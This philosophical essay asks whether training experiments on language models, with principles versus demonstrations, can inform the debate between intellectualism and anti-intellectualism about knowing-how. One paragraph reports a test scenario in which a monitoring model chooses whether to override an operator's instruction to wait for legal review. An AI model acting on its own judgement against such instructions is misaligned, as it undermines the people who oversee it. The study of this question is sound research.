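# Whether AI training experiments can count as evidence in the philosophical debate over knowing-how

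## The dispute over knowing-how and the proposed test

Knowing-how is the knowledge a person has when they know how to do something, such as swim or give tactful advice. Philosophers contrast it with knowing-that, or propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case, such as knowing that Paris is in France. Intellectualists think knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. On their view, to know how to do something is to know some proposition, usually one about a way to do it. Anti-intellectualists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, anti-intellectualism was the received view for a long time, until a revival of intellectualism reopened the question about twenty-five years ago. The dispute extends to knowing how to act well, and here language models seem to offer a new kind of evidence. Developers can train a model on written principles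 of conduct or on examples of good conduct, and the success of one method over the other might seem to favour one side.

Someone who has read swimming manuals may know that a swimmer breathes out under water and that a body with full lungs floats. This person may still sink in the deep end, while a child who could state neither fact swims a length without trouble.

The moral case is similar, though it is harder to say what is missing. A young doctor has to tell a woman that her husband has died. He knows that he should find a quiet room, use the word "died", and then stop talking. He follows these steps in order but sounds like a safety announcement. An older nurse who never took the course notices that the woman keeps looking at the door, and fetches her sister before anyone says another word. It is natural to blame the swimmer's body, but the doctor is physically able to say everything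 the nurse would. An intellectualist can say that the nurse knows more, for instance that this woman should not hear the rest alone. The anti-intellectualist will answer that a person could know that too and still fail to notice when it matters.

### Ryle's regress

The modern debate starts with *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), in which the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because the agent considers a proposition, typically a rule, that then guides the action. Ryle objected that people can also consider a rule well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of considering a proposition, and that act had to be intelligent too, it would need a still earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

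How much damage this does depends on which premises an intellectualist has to accept. One reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three:

- Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition.
- To use one's knowledge of a proposition, one must contemplate that proposition.

Contemplating a proposition is an action, so anyone who does it must use their knowledge of how to contemplate it. If that knowledge consists in knowing another proposition, they must contemplate that one too, and so on without end. People do manage to act, so at least one premise is false. Ryle's followers reject the premise that knowing-how consists in knowing a proposition.

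Intellectualists would rather give up the claim about contemplation. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes, which shows they know the door opens that way, without putting the thought into words. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, whose 2001 paper revived intellectualism, added that only intentional actions draw on knowing-how, so a clown who tumbles on purpose uses it, unlike a clumsy man who trips. A driver who brakes at a red light need not intend to contemplate that the light is red. If contemplation can happen unintentionally, it need not draw on knowing-how, and the regress never starts.

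These replies seem effective against anyone who thinks that using knowledge means reciting it inwardly. They are less effective against a version of the argument that the encyclopedia credits to Brian Weatherson (2017), which replaces intentional action with intelligent performance. Suppose a person knows a dozen maxims and applies the right one. That is an intelligent performance even if they never decided to do it. If it requires knowing-how, and knowing-how is knowledge of a further proposition, then the person must apply that proposition intelligently too. Intellectualists can answer that choosing the right maxim may only be evidence of knowing-how, and that knowing-how need not guide the choice. They can also argue, as Stanley did in 2011, that if using knowing-that always requires further knowing-how, it is hard to see why using knowing-how should not, in which case Ryle faces a regress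 too. The exchange is unresolved, but it isolates the disputed question of how a person gets from having the right proposition to using it at the right moment.

### The stupid chess player

Ryle's other argument, from insufficiency, addresses that point directly. In his example, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, recites them correctly on demand, and still plays stupidly. Ryle concludes that no set of truths would make the stupid player clever if he learned them.

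Ryle expects the reply that the stupid player has learned the maxims only by rote, and would play well if he attended to the relevant one during the game. He answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the maxim when he needs it. Even if it occurred to him by luck, he might not see that it was appropriate, or how to apply it. Ryle adapts a puzzle of Lewis Carroll's to show that more information would not help. A pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the proposition that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still does not see that the conclusion follows, so the teacher adds another proposition, and so on. The pupil lacks the ability to make the inference, and for Ryle, knowing a rule of inference is being able to make such inferences.

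One can object that the maxims a chess player can state are only a small part of the truth about chess. A strong player may also have much tacit knowledge, which guides play even if the player can't state it. If so, the story shows only that the truths a player can state are not enough. Ryle knew of this reply and called it a shuffle. He thought that an intellectualist who credits people with "implicit" knowledge of rules still has to explain why someone could not have all that knowledge and be a fool in practice. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't prove that nobody could meet it.

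### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Stanley and Williamson tried to meet it by adding a condition on how a person holds the proposition. Their example, as *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* reproduces it, is the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". Put generally, the analysis runs:

> A person S knows how to do X if and only if, for some contextually relevant way w, (a) S knows that w is a way for S to do X, and (b) S entertains this proposition under a practical mode of presentation.

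Under the first condition, (a), knowing how to do X means knowing an answer to the question "How could I do X?", much as knowing where the station is means knowing an answer to "Where is the station?". This condition is too weak by itself, as a case Pavese uses in *Skill in Epistemology II* shows. A learner at the poolside watches someone swim. Her instructor points at the swimmer and tells the learner that she could swim in that way too. The instructor is right and the learner believes her. The learner now knows, of a particular way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim, so she satisfies condition (a). But she might drown if thrown into the pool. She does not know how to swim in the sense that matters, and without condition (b) the analysis would wrongly imply that she does.

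A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. The philosopher of language David Kaplan imagined seeing, reflected in a window, a man whose trousers seem to be on fire. If the man is oneself, the thoughts "his trousers are on fire" and "my trousers are on fire" may be ways of grasping the same proposition, but they lead to very different behaviour. Intellectualists who follow Stanley and Williamson hold that a similar difference separates the learner from the swimmer. Both know that a certain way is a way to swim, but the learner thinks of it as what that man over there is doing, while the swimmer thinks of it in a manner that can guide her own limbs.

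Critics have found this clause obscure, and John Koethe worried in 2002 that it presupposes the notion of knowing-how that the analysis is supposed to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes does not adequately solve the insufficiency problem. Stanley later tried to do without them by suggesting that "that is how you could swim" is ambiguous. It may mean that the learner could swim that way after training, or that she can do so in her present physical state, and only knowledge of the second kind would count as knowing how. Glick objects to this too, with the case of Mary, a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims while her body stays the same. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

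Pavese has tried to make the clause less mysterious by comparing a practical mode of presentation to a computer program. A program specifies a complex task by breaking it down into the smallest operations a system can already execute and combining them in ways it can also execute. Representing swimming practically would mean representing it through instructions one can carry out. This makes the clause clearer, but it also puts ability inside the intellectualist's account of knowledge, so a follower of Ryle may wonder how much is left to argue about. Intellectualists now agree with Ryle that the chess player could recite every maxim without knowing how to play well, but they think the player lacks a better grasp of propositions, which Ryle denies.

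### From swimming to conduct

Dougherty (2020), in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, traces the distinction to a 1940 paper on conscience, which Ryle wrote well before he used chess as an example. In it, Ryle separates "academic" from "operative" knowledge of a moral principle. A person has academic knowledge if they readily state the principle, and other things that presuppose it, when it is relevant. They show operative knowledge by regularly acting on the principle and by feeling guilty, or resolving to reform, when they fail to. Ryle compares this with swimming. He knows "in a certain sense" how to swim because he has read the textbooks and watched others, but nobody would say that he really knows unless he usually succeeds when he tries.

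Ryle's 1945 address also discusses moral conduct. He lists knowing how to behave at funerals beside knowing how to make good jokes, and he argues that a person may know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, because advising takes extra skills of abstraction and expression. A good adviser may also behave badly. Dougherty notes that Ryle later gave up the idea that virtue is a kind of skill, so the 1945 position is not his last word on ethics. It is still the position that matters for moral competence, the capacity to judge and act well for morally relevant reasons.

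That definition follows a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises it as a distinction between moral performance, which is the production of morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is the underlying capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from its use on particular occasions. We often explain people's good performance by their competence, but Haas and colleagues doubt that we can do the same with language models, because of what they call the facsimile problem. A model that gives a good answer to a moral question may be reasoning about it or reproducing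 patterns from its training data, and the answer alone does not show which.

Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, told the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that models have in effect already seen the moral test questions experts wrote for people, along with commentary on the answers, so a high score shows little. A better test would use unfamiliar cases and vary their details. A model's verdict on a lie should depend on whether the lie is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether someone tells it on a Monday. The paper also reports that models have given opposite answers to identical questions when researchers switched from multiple choice to short open-ended replies.

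Libert and colleagues measured this kind of instability in nine leading models. In one of their three scenarios, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a developing chemical leak and has to choose between intervening immediately and obeying an instruction to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of severity, and ran every combination 100 times. Changing only the wording shifted the rate at which a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three scenarios. Three artificial dilemmas, each with one yes-or-no decision under time pressure, are limited evidence for a general verdict on models. A model could also pass such a test by being consistently wrong for bad reasons. Still, a choice that changes with the phrasing is poor evidence that a model responds to moral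 reasons.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines "moral competence" differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, this definition leaves out the reasons for acting, since a good enough mimic also acts in accordance with principles. The paper's evaluation is closer to Haas's idea, because it scores how well a model identifies and weighs the morally relevant features of a case.

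### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and about 0.11 if it was 0.9. The program changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats the process over the whole corpus. Nobody enters facts or rules as such, but the corpus contains advice columns, etiquette manuals and novels in which people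 break bad news well or badly, so a pretrained model has already processed many moral principles and examples.

In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This is often still next-token prediction, but on material such as conversations in which an assistant replies as the developer would like.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of predicting text the developer supplies. A scoring system grades the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grades usually come from a second model trained to predict which answers human raters prefer. The grader can also be a model that compares answers with a written list of principles, as in Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022.

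Developers train a constitution-trained model on texts that state or discuss principles of conduct. A text about breaking bad news might explain that an assistant should be plain about what has happened, find out what the person already knows and let them set the pace, and might also give the reasons. The text could be the developer's constitution, a document describing the values and conduct the developer wants from the model, or one of many machine-written articles that carry the same content and resemble pretraining text. Training on such articles is called synthetic document fine-tuning. None of these texts has to contain a conversation in which someone breaks bad news. Developers train an example-trained model on such conversations, without any statement of the principles. If they use next-token prediction for both models, the training arithmetic is identical and only the content of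 the text differs.

In the first stage of the 2022 version of Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developers then fine-tune it on the revised answers. The principles shape those answers, but the model is not trained to predict the text of the principles. By the definitions above, this stage is therefore closer to example training than the name "Constitutional AI" suggests.

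### The proposed test

In the proposed test, developers train one copy of a pretrained model on texts that state and explain principles of good conduct, and another copy on demonstrations of the same conduct without the principles. They then test both models out of distribution, on situations unlike those in either training set. For example, models trained on conversations about bad medical news might have to help a manager tell a loyal employee that he has lost his job. Judges would then compare the replies without knowing which model wrote which. If the model trained on principles does better, the intellectualist reads this as a sign that knowing how to act well consists in knowing the right propositions. If the model trained on examples does better, the anti-intellectualist can cite Ryle, who held that people learn truths by instruction but methods only by discipline, and that no amount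 of knowing-that adds up to knowing-how. Either reading also needs a bridge premise that links a result about models to a claim about what knowing-how is.

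## What each theory predicts about training

Intellectualism and anti-intellectualism are not theories of how people learn, so neither makes a prediction about training by itself. The argument behind the proposed test needs at least four premises:

- The two models differ only in what their developers taught them.
- Texts about principles teach propositions, and demonstrations teach skill.
- A model's conduct in unfamiliar situations measures its moral competence.
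- What holds of these models holds of knowing-how in general.

Suppose the constitution-trained model gives the manager better help than the demonstration-trained model when he has to dismiss his loyal employee. If the models differ only in what their developers taught them, the difference in teaching explains the difference in help. If the texts taught propositions and the demonstrations taught skill, then learning propositions improved conduct more than learning skill did. If conduct also measures moral competence and the models are representative of people, then propositions contribute more than skill to people's moral competence. The intellectualist concludes that knowing how to act well consists in knowing propositions. An anti-intellectualist can argue in the same way from the opposite result.

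### Doubts about the premises

Developers can come close to making the two copies differ only in their added training by matching the amount of added text. Determining what that training contributed is harder. If the model had already acquired the competence in pretraining, a few texts of either kind might only bring it out, and the better score would show which kind does so more effectively.

The premise about what texts and demonstrations teach is open to more objections. A text that explains why a doctor should pause after the word "died" contains a small example. A reader of fifty good conversations may notice that the speakers always pause, and so learn a principle that nobody stated. Researchers can check this premise by looking for tacit principles inside a model trained on examples. The constitution-trained model also may not grasp what its texts mean. If it has only learned to continue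 sentences about pausing, its failures are not evidence about what propositional knowledge can do. Tests of whether a model acts on a principle it can state, or states a principle it acts on, bear on the same premise.

Behavior can make a person or a model look more or less competent than they are. Philosophers on both sides accept that ability is not sufficient for knowing-how, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case from Katherine Hawley. Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing. Susie reliably annoys Joe but does not know how to annoy him. Similarly, a model might reliably comfort grieving people without knowing how to, because its training data happened to consist of short replies and grieving people happen to prefer them. The facsimile problem is a more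 general form of this worry.

Some intellectualists hold that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. Their standard case is Pat, a ski instructor who for twenty years has taught stunts he has never been able to perform. Some of his students have competed in the Olympics. Bengson, Moffett and Wright put the case to 190 people in 2009, and 81 per cent judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he is unable to do them. If these intellectualists are right, a model could know how to break bad news and still do it badly.

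Barker (2024) argues in *Knowing How and Being Able* that the case depends on an ambiguity. Pat knows how *one* could perform the stunts, but the 2001 intellectualist analysis is about knowing how *one could do it oneself*, and there is little reason to think that Pat knows this. Barker concludes that both sides should accept that knowing-how entails ability. That would make the test somewhat better, since repeated failure by a model with every opportunity to succeed would then count against its knowing how. It would not help with Susie's case, where the problem is that she succeeds.

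The last premise requires a broad generalisation from language models to people. A person who learns tact from a book also has a body and a lifetime of seeing when remarks upset people, and a language model has neither. Someone who generalises from the model has to explain why these differences don't matter. They matter less if the disputed claim is that something is impossible, because a single case would refute it.

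### How a competence is acquired and what it consists in

Even if all four premises are true, they are about what produces a competence, while the conclusion is about what the competence is. Two nurses might be equally good at talking to bereaved families, though one took a course and studied the guidelines and the other spent ten years on a ward beside an experienced colleague. Their histories do not settle whether they now have the same kind of knowledge, or whether that knowledge is propositional. The test needs a further premise, that the way a learner acquires knowing-how reveals what it consists in, and both sides have reasons to reject it.

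An intellectualist can say that examples teach propositions, and one who requires a practical mode of presentation can also expect reading to fall short. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) imagine a brilliant neuroscientist, John, who is paralysed from birth and learns every proposition in the books and papers of an ideal neuroscience. He grasps the propositions that allow him to ride a bicycle only after an operation lets him move. Philosophers who describe John this way could accept that a constitution-trained model behaved badly, and say that it was still in John's position before the operation.

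A constitution is something like testimony from a developer to a model, so the test resembles an older argument from testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Poston (2016). Mark knows that Turin is in northern Italy and tells John, who then knows it too. Mark also knows how John could swim and tells him, but John still does not know how to swim. The objection is that if knowing-how were a kind of knowing-that, telling should work in both cases.

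Intellectualists can reply to Poston that telling does not pass on every kind of propositional knowledge. A witness who saw a murder knows who did it in a way that a juror who heard it from the prosecutor does not, but the witness still knows a proposition. Although this reply is reasonable, intellectualists who explain why telling so often fails cannot also claim that their theory strongly predicts successful telling.

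Anti-intellectualists can equally accept that a model could improve by reading about good conduct, even if the resulting competence were not propositional. Ryle describes novices in logic who learn a formula by heart and only later learn to spot the same pattern in arguments on quite different subjects. He thinks the formula helps them, though knowing it is not yet knowing how to argue. Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that experts act without following rules, compared rules to the training wheels on a child's bicycle.

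Someone who has learned to use a hammer can think "it is used like *this*", and an observer apparently cannot have quite the same thought. Intellectualists want to say that having such thoughts is part of knowing how to hammer. Glick replies that the person may be able to have the thought only because they already know how to hammer. Both accounts predict that the thought and the skill occur together, so finding them together in many trained models would not show which one explains the other.

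### Imparting and inculcating

Ryle comes closest to a prediction about learning in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he writes, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". He adds that inculcation is gradual while imparting is relatively sudden. He thinks it makes sense to ask at what moment someone learned a truth, but not at what moment they acquired a skill.

Read as a claim about speed, this doesn't help with models, because training changes the weights in small steps whatever the text is about, so a model learns a principle gradually too. Intellectualists can also explain gradual learning in people. Pavese points out that someone can know in part who came to a party, or know a better answer than a friend does, although this is knowledge of propositions. Learning a skill might likewise mean learning a practical answer part by part. For Stanley and Williamson, a skill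 is a disposition to form knowledge suited to guiding an activity, and dispositions come in degrees. A person can come to know the relevant facts faster, know more of them, or get better information. For example, a nurse who used to take a minute to notice that a woman was looking at the door, and now notices at once, has become faster.

The word "only" looks more promising. If procedures can only be inculcated, no amount of text about good conduct should be enough to produce it. But it is unclear whether training a model on documents counts as imparting or inculcating. The documents state truths, yet the training program repeatedly corrects the model's predictions, which looks more like drill than being told something. In this drill, the model practises writing about bad news. Ryle thought that putting forward judgements has its own standards, so a Rylean can say that the constitution-trained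 model has acquired a skill in writing about good conduct, and that nobody knows in advance how far this skill will help it in conversation.

Ryle's chess example gives no firmer prediction, because he claims only that the maxims *might* not be enough. A model that learned them and then played well would not contradict him. It would be a problem for the much stronger view that learning maxims can never contribute to playing well, but Ryle's remarks about novices in logic show that he doesn't hold that view.

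### Knowledge without a code

The test also conflates intellectualism with codifiability, the claim that a finite set of general principles can capture right conduct. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) accepts that virtue is knowledge but denies that anyone could codify that knowledge.

McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and the judgements that come from a reliable sensitivity count as knowledge. They need not have the concept of kindness, as long as on each occasion they see some action as "the thing to do". McDowell finds it implausible that an adult's moral outlook would fit into a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, there would be cases where applying them mechanically struck even their author as wrong.

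McDowell argues that consistent judgements don't show that the author was following a rule all along and hasn't finished writing it down. He uses an example of Wittgenstein's, in which a pupil who has learned to "add 2" continues the series correctly as far as 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted the ordinary rule, so no finite run of correct answers can reveal an inner mechanism that guarantees the rest. McDowell thinks our confidence that other people will continue correctly rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, even in arithmetic, and he doesn't take the example as a reason to doubt them. If so, a moral judgement that depends on such a sense, rather than on a formula, is not inferior for that reason.

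McDowell therefore needs another account of how a virtuous person decides. Suppose someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. A codifier might explain this by a ranking that puts friendship above pleasure. McDowell denies that anyone could lay down such rankings in advance for every situation, because on another occasion a person's rights may matter more than a friend's feelings. On his view, the virtuous person is able to see which fact matters in the case at hand. The older nurse who notices the woman looking at the door, and sees that she should act on it, seems to have the same ability.

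The argument is controversial, and it is strongest against rules that are supposed to hold without exception. It might not defeat principles that state only what counts for or against an action, though someone would still have to judge how to weigh those considerations in a given case.

McDowell's account of teaching fits the proposed test badly. His pupil is told or shown what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why that is the thing to do, and then goes on to new instances without further advice. Remarkable as this may seem, he thinks it would be even harder to explain how the pupil guessed a universal formula from so little. The test separates the instances from the talk, and he gives no reason to expect either to work alone. He also thinks this kind of teaching works against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life, so it is unclear whether he should expect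 it to work on a language model.

A successful constitution would not refute him either. He expects any attempt to put a conception of how to live into words to contain rough generalisations and examples followed by "and so on", which rely on a listener who has caught on. A long constitution that gives reasons and discusses cases may be an attempt of this kind. If a model trained on it behaves well, the document may have changed which situations the model treats as alike, without supplying premises from which anyone could deduce the right action.

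McDowell asks whether virtue is knowledge and compares that knowledge to perception, so it would be a stretch to call his paper a defence of intellectualism. But some intellectualists do not require a code. For Stanley and Williamson, a good conversationalist knows at one moment that she should speak now, and at another that she should stop now. These are different propositions, and she may have no general formula for when to speak. They agree with Ryle that some skills may be impossible to specify finitely without words like "this" and "now". Dreyfus argued that because experts do not rely on rules, reasons do not guide them at all. Stanley and Williamson reply that he assumed every reason must be a general rule.

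Ryle says that principles in some way govern skilled performance, and that we can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. He could therefore accept a good written code for behaving at funerals and still deny that knowing the code is knowing how to behave.

Training on a constitution therefore tests the usefulness of general principles, not of propositional knowledge as such. If the constitution-trained model fails the dismissed employee, an intellectualist can say that it learned some general propositions but lacks the disposition to know, in the conversation, that *this* man needs to hear about his pension before any sympathy. An anti-intellectualist may object that this account explains the skill mostly by a disposition. Stanley and Williamson answer that it is a disposition to *know*, so knowledge still defines the skill. The objection seems reasonable to raise,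 but comparing training texts would not settle it.

### Knowing-that as a kind of ability

Practicalists also reject the contrast between knowing-that and knowing-how, but they do so by holding that knowing-that is a form of knowing-how. On Stephen Hetherington's version, knowing a fact is being able to represent it accurately in various ways. A woman knows that she is in France if she can correctly form that belief, state it, justify it, answer related questions, and so on.

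Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, support this view with neuroscience. They argue that nervous systems build internal models of the world and use them to guide action. On their account, to know a fact is both to have and to exercise a certain know-how, which consists of knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in it, use the representation to guide action when needed, and store traces of it. They call a representation explicit if the agent can put it into words with fairly little computation, and implicit if doing so takes a lot of computation or is impossible.

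If this is right, texts and demonstrations both teach abilities, and the premise that texts teach propositions while demonstrations teach skill is false. A model that writes a good essay on letting bereaved people set the pace, and then hurries a widow through the paperwork, would have some of the abilities that make up knowing the principle but lack the ability to use it. A model that lets people set the pace but cannot describe what it is doing might have the same knowledge implicitly. Applying the account to moral principles goes further than Piccinini and Hetherington do, since they limit it to the basic empirical knowledge that most animals can have. But a practicalist who did extend it would see the training experiment as comparing two sets of abilities, so no result would support intellectualism.

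### Four outcomes

The table shows how each theory could explain the possible results. "Works" means that the model acts well in situations unlike its training data.

| Outcome | Intellectualism | Ryle's anti-intellectualism | Practicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone works | The text supplied the right propositions | The text helped to build a skill, or drew out an existing one | The ability to represent principles extended to using them |
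| Examples alone work | The examples taught propositions that the text left out, or a practical grasp of them | Practice taught what telling could not | Practice supplied abilities to guide action that the text did not |
| Both work | Two routes led to the same propositions | Two routes led to the same skill | Two routes led to overlapping abilities |
| Neither works | The model learned the wrong propositions, or grasped them in the wrong way | The model had too little practice, or the wrong kind | Neither kind of training supplied the needed abilities |

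Each theory can explain every result, but some of the explanations are more plausible than others. Success with text alone would be awkward for a Rylean if the model's earlier training had included no conversations of the relevant kind, because there would be no earlier skill for the text to draw out. Success with examples alone would be awkward for an intellectualist who also believed that the skill could be codified and that the developers had written the right code. Both difficulties depend on something added to the theory, either a fact about the model's history or a claim about what people can write down.

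### How far a result should move belief

A theory can be compatible with every outcome and still make some outcomes more probable than others. Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much this matters. Suppose for simplicity that intellectualism (I) and anti-intellectualism (A) are the only candidates, and let E be the result that the constitution-trained model does better. Then:

> P(I given E) = P(E given I) × P(I) / [P(E given I) × P(I) + P(E given A) × P(A)]

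The numbers in this example are invented. Two people each begin with a probability of 0.5 for each theory. The first thinks the result has a probability of 0.6 if intellectualism is true and 0.5 if anti-intellectualism is true. After seeing the result, their probability for intellectualism should be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55, only slightly higher than before. The second person puts the two likelihoods at 0.9 and 0.2, so the same result should raise their probability for intellectualism to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

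These two people can agree about every score in the experiment because they differ only over the bridge premises. To justify likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, one has to be confident that the texts taught propositions and the demonstrations taught skill, that conduct measured competence, that models resemble other knowers in the relevant way, and that how a competence is acquired reveals what it consists in. Doubts about any of these premises bring the likelihoods closer together. For instance, if the texts might have taught a skill, an anti-intellectualist has no strong reason to expect training on them to fail.

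Most people will be unsure whether the premises are true. Suppose someone gives them a probability of 0.3, whichever theory is true. If the premises hold, this person gives the result a probability of 0.9 under intellectualism and 0.2 under anti-intellectualism. If the premises are false, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The overall probability of the result is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 under intellectualism and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.41 under anti-intellectualism. Starting from even odds, this person should end up giving intellectualism a probability of about 0.63. To reach 0.75, they would have needed to give the premises a probability of 0.75 before seeing the result.

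Repeating the experiment with the same pretrained model and the same sort of text adds less evidence than running independent experiments. With likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, each favourable result multiplies the odds by 1.2, so ten would raise the probability of intellectualism from 0.5 to about 0.86 if the results were independent given either theory. They are not independent when the experiments share a model and a sort of text, because an anti-intellectualist who explains the first result by what the model learned in pretraining will expect the other nine as well.

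## How evidence from human patients and from language has been used

Philosophers have already brought empirical evidence into the dispute over knowing-how, drawing on studies of people with amnesia, the grammar of English and tests of what ordinary people mean by "knows how". How they treated that evidence is a fair guide to how they would treat results from training experiments on language models.

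### The patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. Scoville removed both hippocampi, structures deep in the temporal lobes that help to form memories, and much of the surrounding tissue. Afterward H.M. scored slightly better on an IQ test than before and could repeat six or seven digits, but he forgot new events soon after they happened.

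The psychologist Brenda Milner asked the patient H.M. to trace the outline of a star while seeing the star, the pencil and his hand only in a mirror. De Brigard (2019) reports in *Know-How, Intellectualism, and Memory Systems* that H.M. completed 39 trials over three days, getting steadily faster and making fewer errors. Yet each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported similar learning in patients whose amnesia had three different causes. They separated declarative memory (for facts and events) from procedural memory (for skills), and wrote that the nervous system reflects the old distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Other researchers later found the opposite pattern. Patients with Parkinson's disease did not master a game of predicting the weather from unreliable clues, but they did as well as healthy people on a recognition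 test. Patients with amnesia learned the game but did badly on the test. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation. It is better evidence of separate systems than H.M.'s case alone, because it rules out the explanation that one task is harder than the other.

The philosopher Michael Devitt used this research against Stanley and Williamson in 2011. His argument has roughly three steps:

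- Knowing-that is declarative knowledge, and knowing-how is procedural knowledge.
- Psychologists have shown that people can acquire procedural knowledge without declarative knowledge.
- So knowing how to do something does not require knowing-that.

Schwartz and Drayson (2019), in *Intellectualism and the argument from cognitive science*, distinguish this from a stronger argument about explanation. Cognitive scientists posit propositional representations, which are internal states structured like sentences, when they need to explain how people draw inferences or put things into words. Someone who tells you that the shop shuts at six and concludes that it is too late to go is doing both, but someone who traces a star better than they did yesterday may be doing neither. Devitt and several other critics infer that we have no scientific reason to think that skills involve propositions.

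### Could procedural memory be propositional?

In his 2011 book *Know How*, Stanley grants for the sake of argument that knowing-how and procedural memory are linked, but denies that this makes knowing-how less propositional. Psychologists already divide declarative memory into episodic memory, for events in one's own life, and semantic memory, for facts such as the names of capital cities. Stanley suggests that the brain stores propositions in both cases but handles those tied to a person's own situation differently. Procedural memory might likewise store propositions about ways of doing things. H.M. would then have lost the ability to store propositions about what had happened to him but kept the ability to store propositions about how to trace a star.

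Jessica Brown objected in 2013 that this makes knowing-how a different kind of propositional knowledge from knowing a country's capital, whereas Stanley and Williamson had seemed to treat the two as the same kind. I don't think this is a problem for someone who holds only that knowing-how consists in knowing a proposition. It matters more to someone who was attracted to intellectualism because it seemed to make learning to swim the same sort of achievement as learning a fact.

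Schwartz and Drayson object instead that Stanley has shown only that procedural memory could be propositional without contradiction, which his critics never denied. His critics claimed that propositions play no part in the best explanation of what H.M. learned, and, according to Schwartz and Drayson, Stanley doesn't offer an explanation in which they do.

### Fresh instructions

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, instead accept that some of what H.M. learned may not have been propositional. They call this part motor acuity, the precision with which a person carries out a movement already selected, and compare it to getting better at judging the angle of a line. A skilled tennis player also has to select the right movements. She has to know what she could do to begin a serve, and she may switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot because of where her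 opponent is standing.

Stanley and Krakauer think this is knowledge of facts even if the player cannot put it into words. They describe a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but can't explain his method. He can still swing his fists and say that *this* is how you do it. So on their view, a person who fails to state something in a psychologist's test may still know it.

Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received and used verbal instructions each time he performed the task. They conclude that he improved his acuity but did not acquire a skill, because the experimenters had to tell him the relevant facts again each day.

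Schwartz and Drayson agree that H.M. used the instructions, but they doubt that a sentence held in mind for a few minutes counts as knowledge. They also argue that the case doesn't generalise. Stanley and Krakauer say that skilled people draw on a large and growing stock of facts. Such a stock would not fit into working memory, which holds a little information for a short time, so it would have to be in long-term declarative memory, which H.M.'s operation had damaged. If he still had a skill, skill does not require such a stock. But this objection assumes that H.M. acquired a skill. Stanley and Krakauer deny this, although they agree with Schwartz and Drayson about what he did with the pencil.

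Even if Stanley and Krakauer are right that skill depends on knowledge of facts, it does not follow that skill is knowledge of facts. van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, see an apparent contradiction in the argument, because they think its claim that skill depends on knowledge rests on treating the two as independent kinds of thing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, is more sympathetic and applies the argument to elite athletes who keep improving. But Ryle, who thought that formulas help novices in logic, could accept that facts help athletes too. Stanley and Krakauer themselves say that knowledge of facts is not all there is to skill, so their paper supports intellectualism less than its title might suggest.

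They also cite a patient called D.A., who had severe damage to both hippocampi. In a 2010 study, Roy and Park taught D.A. and six healthy people to use unfamiliar tools built from a children's construction toy. Each tool acted on a particular object, for example by moving a plastic wheel down a path. D.A. completed the tasks about as quickly as the others during training. After a short distraction, he could not use the tools at all, while the others succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time. This fits the claim that he had kept some dexterity but lost the knowledge of how to begin.

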